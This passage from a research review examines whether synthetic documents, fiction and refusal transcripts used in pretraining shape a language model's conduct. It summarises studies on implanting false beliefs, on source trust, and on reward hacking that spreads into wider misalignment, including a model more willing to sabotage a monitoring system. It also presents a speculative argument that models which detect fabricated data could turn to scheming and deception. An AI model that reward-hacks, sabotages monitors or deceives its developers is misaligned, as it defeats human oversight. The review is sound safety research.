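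The affinity effect gives some reason to expect the refusals to spread. RefuseWeb's rules required a respectful reply and, where it made sense, a constructive alternative, so the characters who refuse mostly sound like an assistant. A teacher who turns down a student may be a better example than a student who turns down a classmate, because the teacher has the helper's role. Minder and colleagues found that a matching marker added little, which also suggests that the missing label did not matter much. A model trained on refusals under thousands of names might depend less on any one marker, which could help when a deployment uses an unusual chat format.

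On the other hand, the result for pretraining-like mixtures suggests that the effect could be weak in a large corpus. A direct test would pretrain separate models on three versions of the same dialogues, one with the assistant's label, one with the names of helpful characters, and one with the names of characters unlike an assistant. It would measure refusals both before and after post-training, since chat training full of refusals could hide differences between the models.

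### Objections to the persona account

Much of this section follows Marks and colleagues in treating the assistant as a character that the model predicts. Research on models' internals gives this idea some support. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. It found them after only 0.22% of the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model, and they still largely worked for steering the model after post-training. The assistant therefore seems to reuse traits that the model learned long before it was trained to play the assistant, at least for the four traits studied.

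The results in *Story Imprinting* are harder to explain on the persona account, which holds that training data changes the assistant by giving evidence about what sort of character it is. A third-person story about two humans gives no direct evidence about the assistant's character, and no familiar type of person talks about bees when told not to do something. *Story Imprinting* proposes a more mechanical explanation. Just before the quirk appears, the model's internal state reflects a helpful speaker who has heard a certain kind of remark. A chat that produces a similar state leads to the same continuation, whether or not the model identifies the assistant with anyone in the story.

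The two accounts may be more similar than this suggests. If the stories teach a model that helpful people talk about bees, and the model already represents the assistant as helpful, the assistant will talk about bees too without becoming a different character. The persona account can explain this, but only without the claim that training mainly selects among characters the model already knows.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior the assistant's character explains. On one view, the network works like a simulation engine, and only the character has goals. On another, the network has its own goals and plays the assistant only while that serves them. If the second view were right, descriptions of a cooperative AI could improve how the network plays the assistant without changing its goals, and testing it with ordinary phishing requests would not reveal the problem.

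A more practical objection is that the account can explain almost any result after the fact. If Claude Sonnet 4 behaves worse under another name, a proponent can say that it switched personas, and if it behaves the same, that it kept its original one. The account becomes testable when researchers say in advance which characters resemble the assistant. The comparison of helpful and dismissive characters met this condition because assistants are obviously helpful.

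In another *Story Imprinting* experiment, the assistant adopted a quirk in 49.6% of chats when the characters who had it were connected with universities such as Yale or MIT, and in 21.7% when they were connected with less prestigious ones. The researchers infer that the model represents the assistant as more like the first group, but their main evidence for this resemblance is the transfer it is supposed to explain. They add that ChatGPT often answers "MIT" when asked where it would have gone to university, but it was running on newer models than the GPT-4.1 they had fine-tuned. Measuring the resemblance from the model's activations before training, and using it to predict which quirk the assistant would adopt more often, would avoid the circularity.

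## Does it matter whether the model takes the document to be true?

Whether the model takes the document to be true probably matters less than one would expect. In experiments, language models absorbed plausible claims even from documents labeled as false, and openly fictional stories changed how models behaved. Belief matters more when a claim contradicts what a model has already learned, because models absorb such claims poorly. Capable models may also recognize documents about good AI systems as fabricated and come to distrust their developers, but this is conjecture.

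The three kinds of text relate to truth differently. A declarative document states that AI systems refuse to write phishing emails. A model could learn to predict those words and still treat the claim as false, just as it can predict the words of a flat-earth website. The story about Corva makes no claims about the real world, so there is nothing in it to disbelieve. Training on a transcript makes the reply itself more probable, whether or not the model has any belief about what AI systems do.

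### Learning which source to trust

Language models can learn that one source is more accurate than another. Another experiment from *Taken out of context* trained GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Each description began with the name of a made-up news source, TechNews or BusinessNews, and the two sources described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included unattributed statements that agreed with one of the two sources.

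The researchers then asked the model about the other 20 chatbots. It gave the TechNews version 98% of the time when TechNews had been right about all 40 chatbots, and 92% of the time when TechNews had been right about only 75% of them. So the model mostly went with the better source instead of dividing its answers in proportion to each source's accuracy.

But the model only had to recall what a chatbot does, and the Pangolin results show that a model can recall a behavior without doing it. The researchers also tried to get the model to act on the more reliable description, but they call those early results inconclusive.

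Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a source's past accuracy changes how much a model learns from new text. They gave random aliases to most of 4,000 famous people and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model in two stages. The first stage included definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag that stands for the source and "xyz" is the alias. It also included questions and answers about the aliases, such as one saying that xyz was a queen. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other tag never did. The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, with the same two tags.

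Afterward, the model answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant. Since both tags were random strings, the model must have learned to treat them differently in the first stage. It predicted both kinds of definition about equally well, so it seems to have learned the definitions from the unreliable source but used them less in its answers.

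As suggested earlier for Cook and colleagues' functions, the first stage may make training on a definition change the model's weights in a direction closer to that of training on the matching answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the gradients and found that they were better aligned for the reliable tag, though they don't know why.

On questions that asked directly for a person's name, the model did better with a third tag it had never seen than with the reliable one, which doesn't fit a simple account of trust. The researchers can't explain this, and it makes the experiment stronger evidence that models learn to discount bad sources than that they learn to trust good ones. The data were also artificial, since real training text has no tag that separates good documents from bad ones so cleanly. A model could perhaps still learn that a certain style of article often conflicts with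 the rest of its training text.

### How firmly models hold implanted claims

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply a model believes false claims it has been taught through synthetic documents. They judged depth by whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, defends it when challenged, and represents it internally in the same way as genuine knowledge. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 documents for each of 24 false claims, along with the same number of ordinary web pages.

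They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to separate implanted false claims from true statements. (They did this part with a smaller model.) The results depended on how plausible the claim was:

| Kind of claim | Example | Did it survive challenges? | Could a probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Usually | No |
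| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf | Usually | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually | Yes |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less reliably | Yes |

A probe's success doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim, because the synthetic documents used more words that express surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe could be detecting traces of that. But the gravity claim also failed a behavioral test of belief. The model used an inverse cube law to solve physics problems, yet it could identify the claim as false when asked to criticize a text containing it.

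How credible the documents looked had almost no effect on how much the models believed their claims. Slocum and colleagues replaced the invented experts and institutions with famous ones, or removed them altogether, and belief stayed about the same. They then began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. This weakened belief only in claims that contradict basic knowledge. When asked, the model could tell that the documents were untrustworthy, so either it didn't use this ability during training or it absorbed the claims anyway.

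This seems to conflict with the experiment on tags, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave their model thousands of examples in which one tag went with wrong answers. A notice at the top of a document gives the model no such practice. The model would have to understand the notice and also learn less from the text below it, and nothing in the training loss rewards that.

Slocum and colleagues did find one framing that kept a model from learning the claims. They trained the model on chats with a system prompt that called the claims false and told the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed the prompt, the model no longer acted as if it believed the claims. They suggest that this training changes how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers. A similar instruction at the top of documents weakened the beliefs but did not fully prevent them.

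The statement that AI systems refuse to write phishing emails is plausible and largely true of current assistants, so disbelief is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Convincing a model that AI systems never deceive anyone would probably be harder, because so much other text contradicts it. Both are guesses based on results from Slocum and colleagues, who implanted isolated facts rather than norms of conduct.

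### Beliefs that don't carry over

Even when a model passes these tests, the belief may not affect what it learns in later training as expected. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) studied this with reward hacking. Models that learn to cheat on programming tasks can become misaligned in other ways too. A prompt that describes the cheating as acceptable during training can prevent this, apparently because the model then has no reason to connect cheating with bad character. Jose and Stastny asked whether training the model on documents beforehand could have the same effect.

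They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) that present reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model came to describe reward hacking favorably, defended that view in debate, and approved of its own cheating. They then taught the model to cheat through reinforcement learning on programming problems with faulty tests. The model became *more* misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The prompt did prevent misalignment in the model trained without the documents.

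Another set of documents worked as intended by introducing a new connection between reward hacking and consequentialism, the view that an action's rightness depends on its results. A model trained on these documents gave more consequentialist answers to moral questions once it had learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add an association much more easily than override an old one. They tested one model and one set of tasks. They also suspect that the first set of documents strengthened the link between reward hacking and misalignment, which would make the failure partly specific to that topic.

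A model's agreement with a document about refusals is therefore weak evidence that the document had its intended effect. Statements that AI systems refuse phishing requests mostly reinforce what a current model has already learned, whereas the claim that an AI would never resist its overseers conflicts with decades of fiction in which it does.

It's also hard to tell belief from compliance. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained models to accept any claim inside a special tag in the prompt. They then checked whether words like "false" and "wrong" appeared in the model's internal activations while it answered. These words appeared much less than in the original model, which suggests that the trained model wasn't internally rejecting the claims. But when the claims were about the model's own situation, they measured only its behavior,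 and they don't say that the model believed the claims. A description of how AI systems act is partly a claim about the model's own situation, because the model is an AI system.

### Why fiction can change behavior

Anthropic's openly fictional stories reduced misalignment, as described earlier, so a document can affect a model without being presented as fact. This has at least two possible explanations.

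The model may have learned something about real AI systems from the stories anyway. People pick up beliefs about police work from crime novels, and a model may be worse than people at separating fiction from fact. The experiments with warning notices support this, since labeling plausible claims as false did little to stop models from absorbing them. Sutradhar and Roger also found that ordinary training on documents about a single false claim made models worse at telling real things from fictional ones.

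Alternatively, the stories may have changed which characters the model predicts. In the sum over characters given earlier, this would change $p(k \mid x)$, the chance that the assistant is a given kind of AI, whereas a new belief about real AI assistants would change $p(\text{refusal} \mid k, x)$, the chance that that kind of AI refuses. A model could therefore predict a conscientious assistant without changing its beliefs about the AI products that companies sell.

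*Story Imprinting* favors this second explanation, because its assistants picked up habits from human characters, whose conduct isn't evidence about real AI systems. The "pretend" experiment also favors it, because the training had no effect on the model's usual character when the model treated a chat as a separate performance. OpenAI's suggestion that documents make misalignment more prominent to a model doesn't require the model to believe them either.

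The two explanations could both be right, but they predict different side effects. If stories work because the model believes them, training on them should make it too optimistic about real AI systems, and it might tell a user that no AI would help with phishing. If stories work by changing expectations, the model's conduct could improve while its answers about other systems stay accurate.

### Could the documents backfire?

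An online post, *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, argues that the method may work for moderately capable models and then fail in ways that are hard to notice. Its author calls the argument speculative.

The argument's premise is that a capable model will recognize the documents as fabricated, because language models are good at inferring where a text comes from and nothing else in the training data refers to these articles and stories. Work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues is cited as evidence that models learn differently from documents of different quality, and the same is expected for real and fabricated ones.

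The next step in the argument is that the character that forms during training has to fit what the model knows about how its developers made it, including that they filled its training data with invented documents because they didn't trust how it would behave. One character from fiction who fits is the child who rebels on learning that its parents raised it on a false picture of the world. *The Matrix* tells a similar story. The author argues that a model that identified with this character would be prone to scheming and deception. The author would prefer honest training data, such as Anthropic's constitution, which doesn't try to change what Claude believes about the world.

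One commenter replied that there is no empirical evidence for this. The commenter thought that a model without a good starting character would probably be more likely to resent later alignment training than a model with one would be to resent the documents that gave it that character. The commenter also saw no need for deception, since developers could tell the model that the stories are synthetic and what they are for. The author agreed that this would be easy and worth doing. Slocum and colleagues' tests of warning notices suggest that it would only slightly weaken the stories' effect on the model, at least for plausible claims.

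Another reply argued that the problem would arise only if the model understood its situation while still reading the documents, or later remembered them in enough detail to reason about them. The commenter doesn't expect the first even of much more capable models. In the second case, the documents would already have given reinforcement learning a good starting point. The model would also have seen many other synthetic texts, such as material meant to teach it about machine learning research, and would have no obvious reason to single out these documents.

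The author responded that a base model doesn't need to be aware of anything. It may store real and synthetic documents differently, and the character that emerges in post-training could then use that difference when it reasons about its origins. The author also thinks a model would care more about documents that appear to describe the outside world than about exercises that build its skills, because only the documents interfere with its beliefs.

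The evidence supports the first premise much better than the others. The original Llama model rated many of the synthetic documents in *Believe It or Not* as highly artificial but still learned from them. Teaching a model about the technique beforehand, with 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post on it, did not weaken the implanted beliefs. Larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, held these beliefs at least as firmly as smaller ones.

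These results may not last. Sutradhar and Roger expect that more capable models could be harder to convince, because they have stronger prior knowledge and are better able to notice a conflict. According to the post, alignment pretraining also uses billions of synthetic tokens, compared with about 20 million per claim in Slocum and colleagues' experiments. No experiment discussed here tests the step from recognition to resentment. The nearest result is that Jose and Stastny's documents made a model somewhat more willing to sabotage a monitoring system even before it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny suggest that the model may have viewed the belief itself negatively, which would be an unintended effect but not a sign that it distrusted its developers.

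### Do synthetic transcripts face the same objection?

Refusal transcripts are usually just as synthetic, and a capable model could recognize them too. But a transcript in which an assistant declines Dell's request doesn't claim that Dell exists or that AI systems in general behave this way, so a model that recognizes it as an exercise has no false belief to discover. By the post's distinction, using such a transcript is closer to training a skill than to inventing a world.

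This protection is weaker for dialogues in pretraining. Maini and colleagues' refusals between teachers and students look like records of real conversations, and they appear among pages where such records are often genuine. A model that objected to invented articles could object to these too.

Models can also learn claims from transcripts. Slocum and colleagues trained models on synthetic chats in which an assistant recommends baking cakes at 450°F, about 100 degrees too hot. When the loss covered both the user's and the assistant's words, the chats implanted this false belief as well as documents did. They were less effective when the loss covered only the assistant's words. A refusal that explains that most fake bank emails come from criminal gangs would likewise teach the model a claim about fraud, whether or not the claim is true.

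Training on a transcript also doesn't always teach the model a reply it will use elsewhere. The chats with the instruction to pretend were transcripts, and the model stopped showing what it had learned from them once the instruction was removed. If the text before a refusal tells the assistant to play a cautious AI for that conversation, the model may learn to refuse Dell only while playing one.
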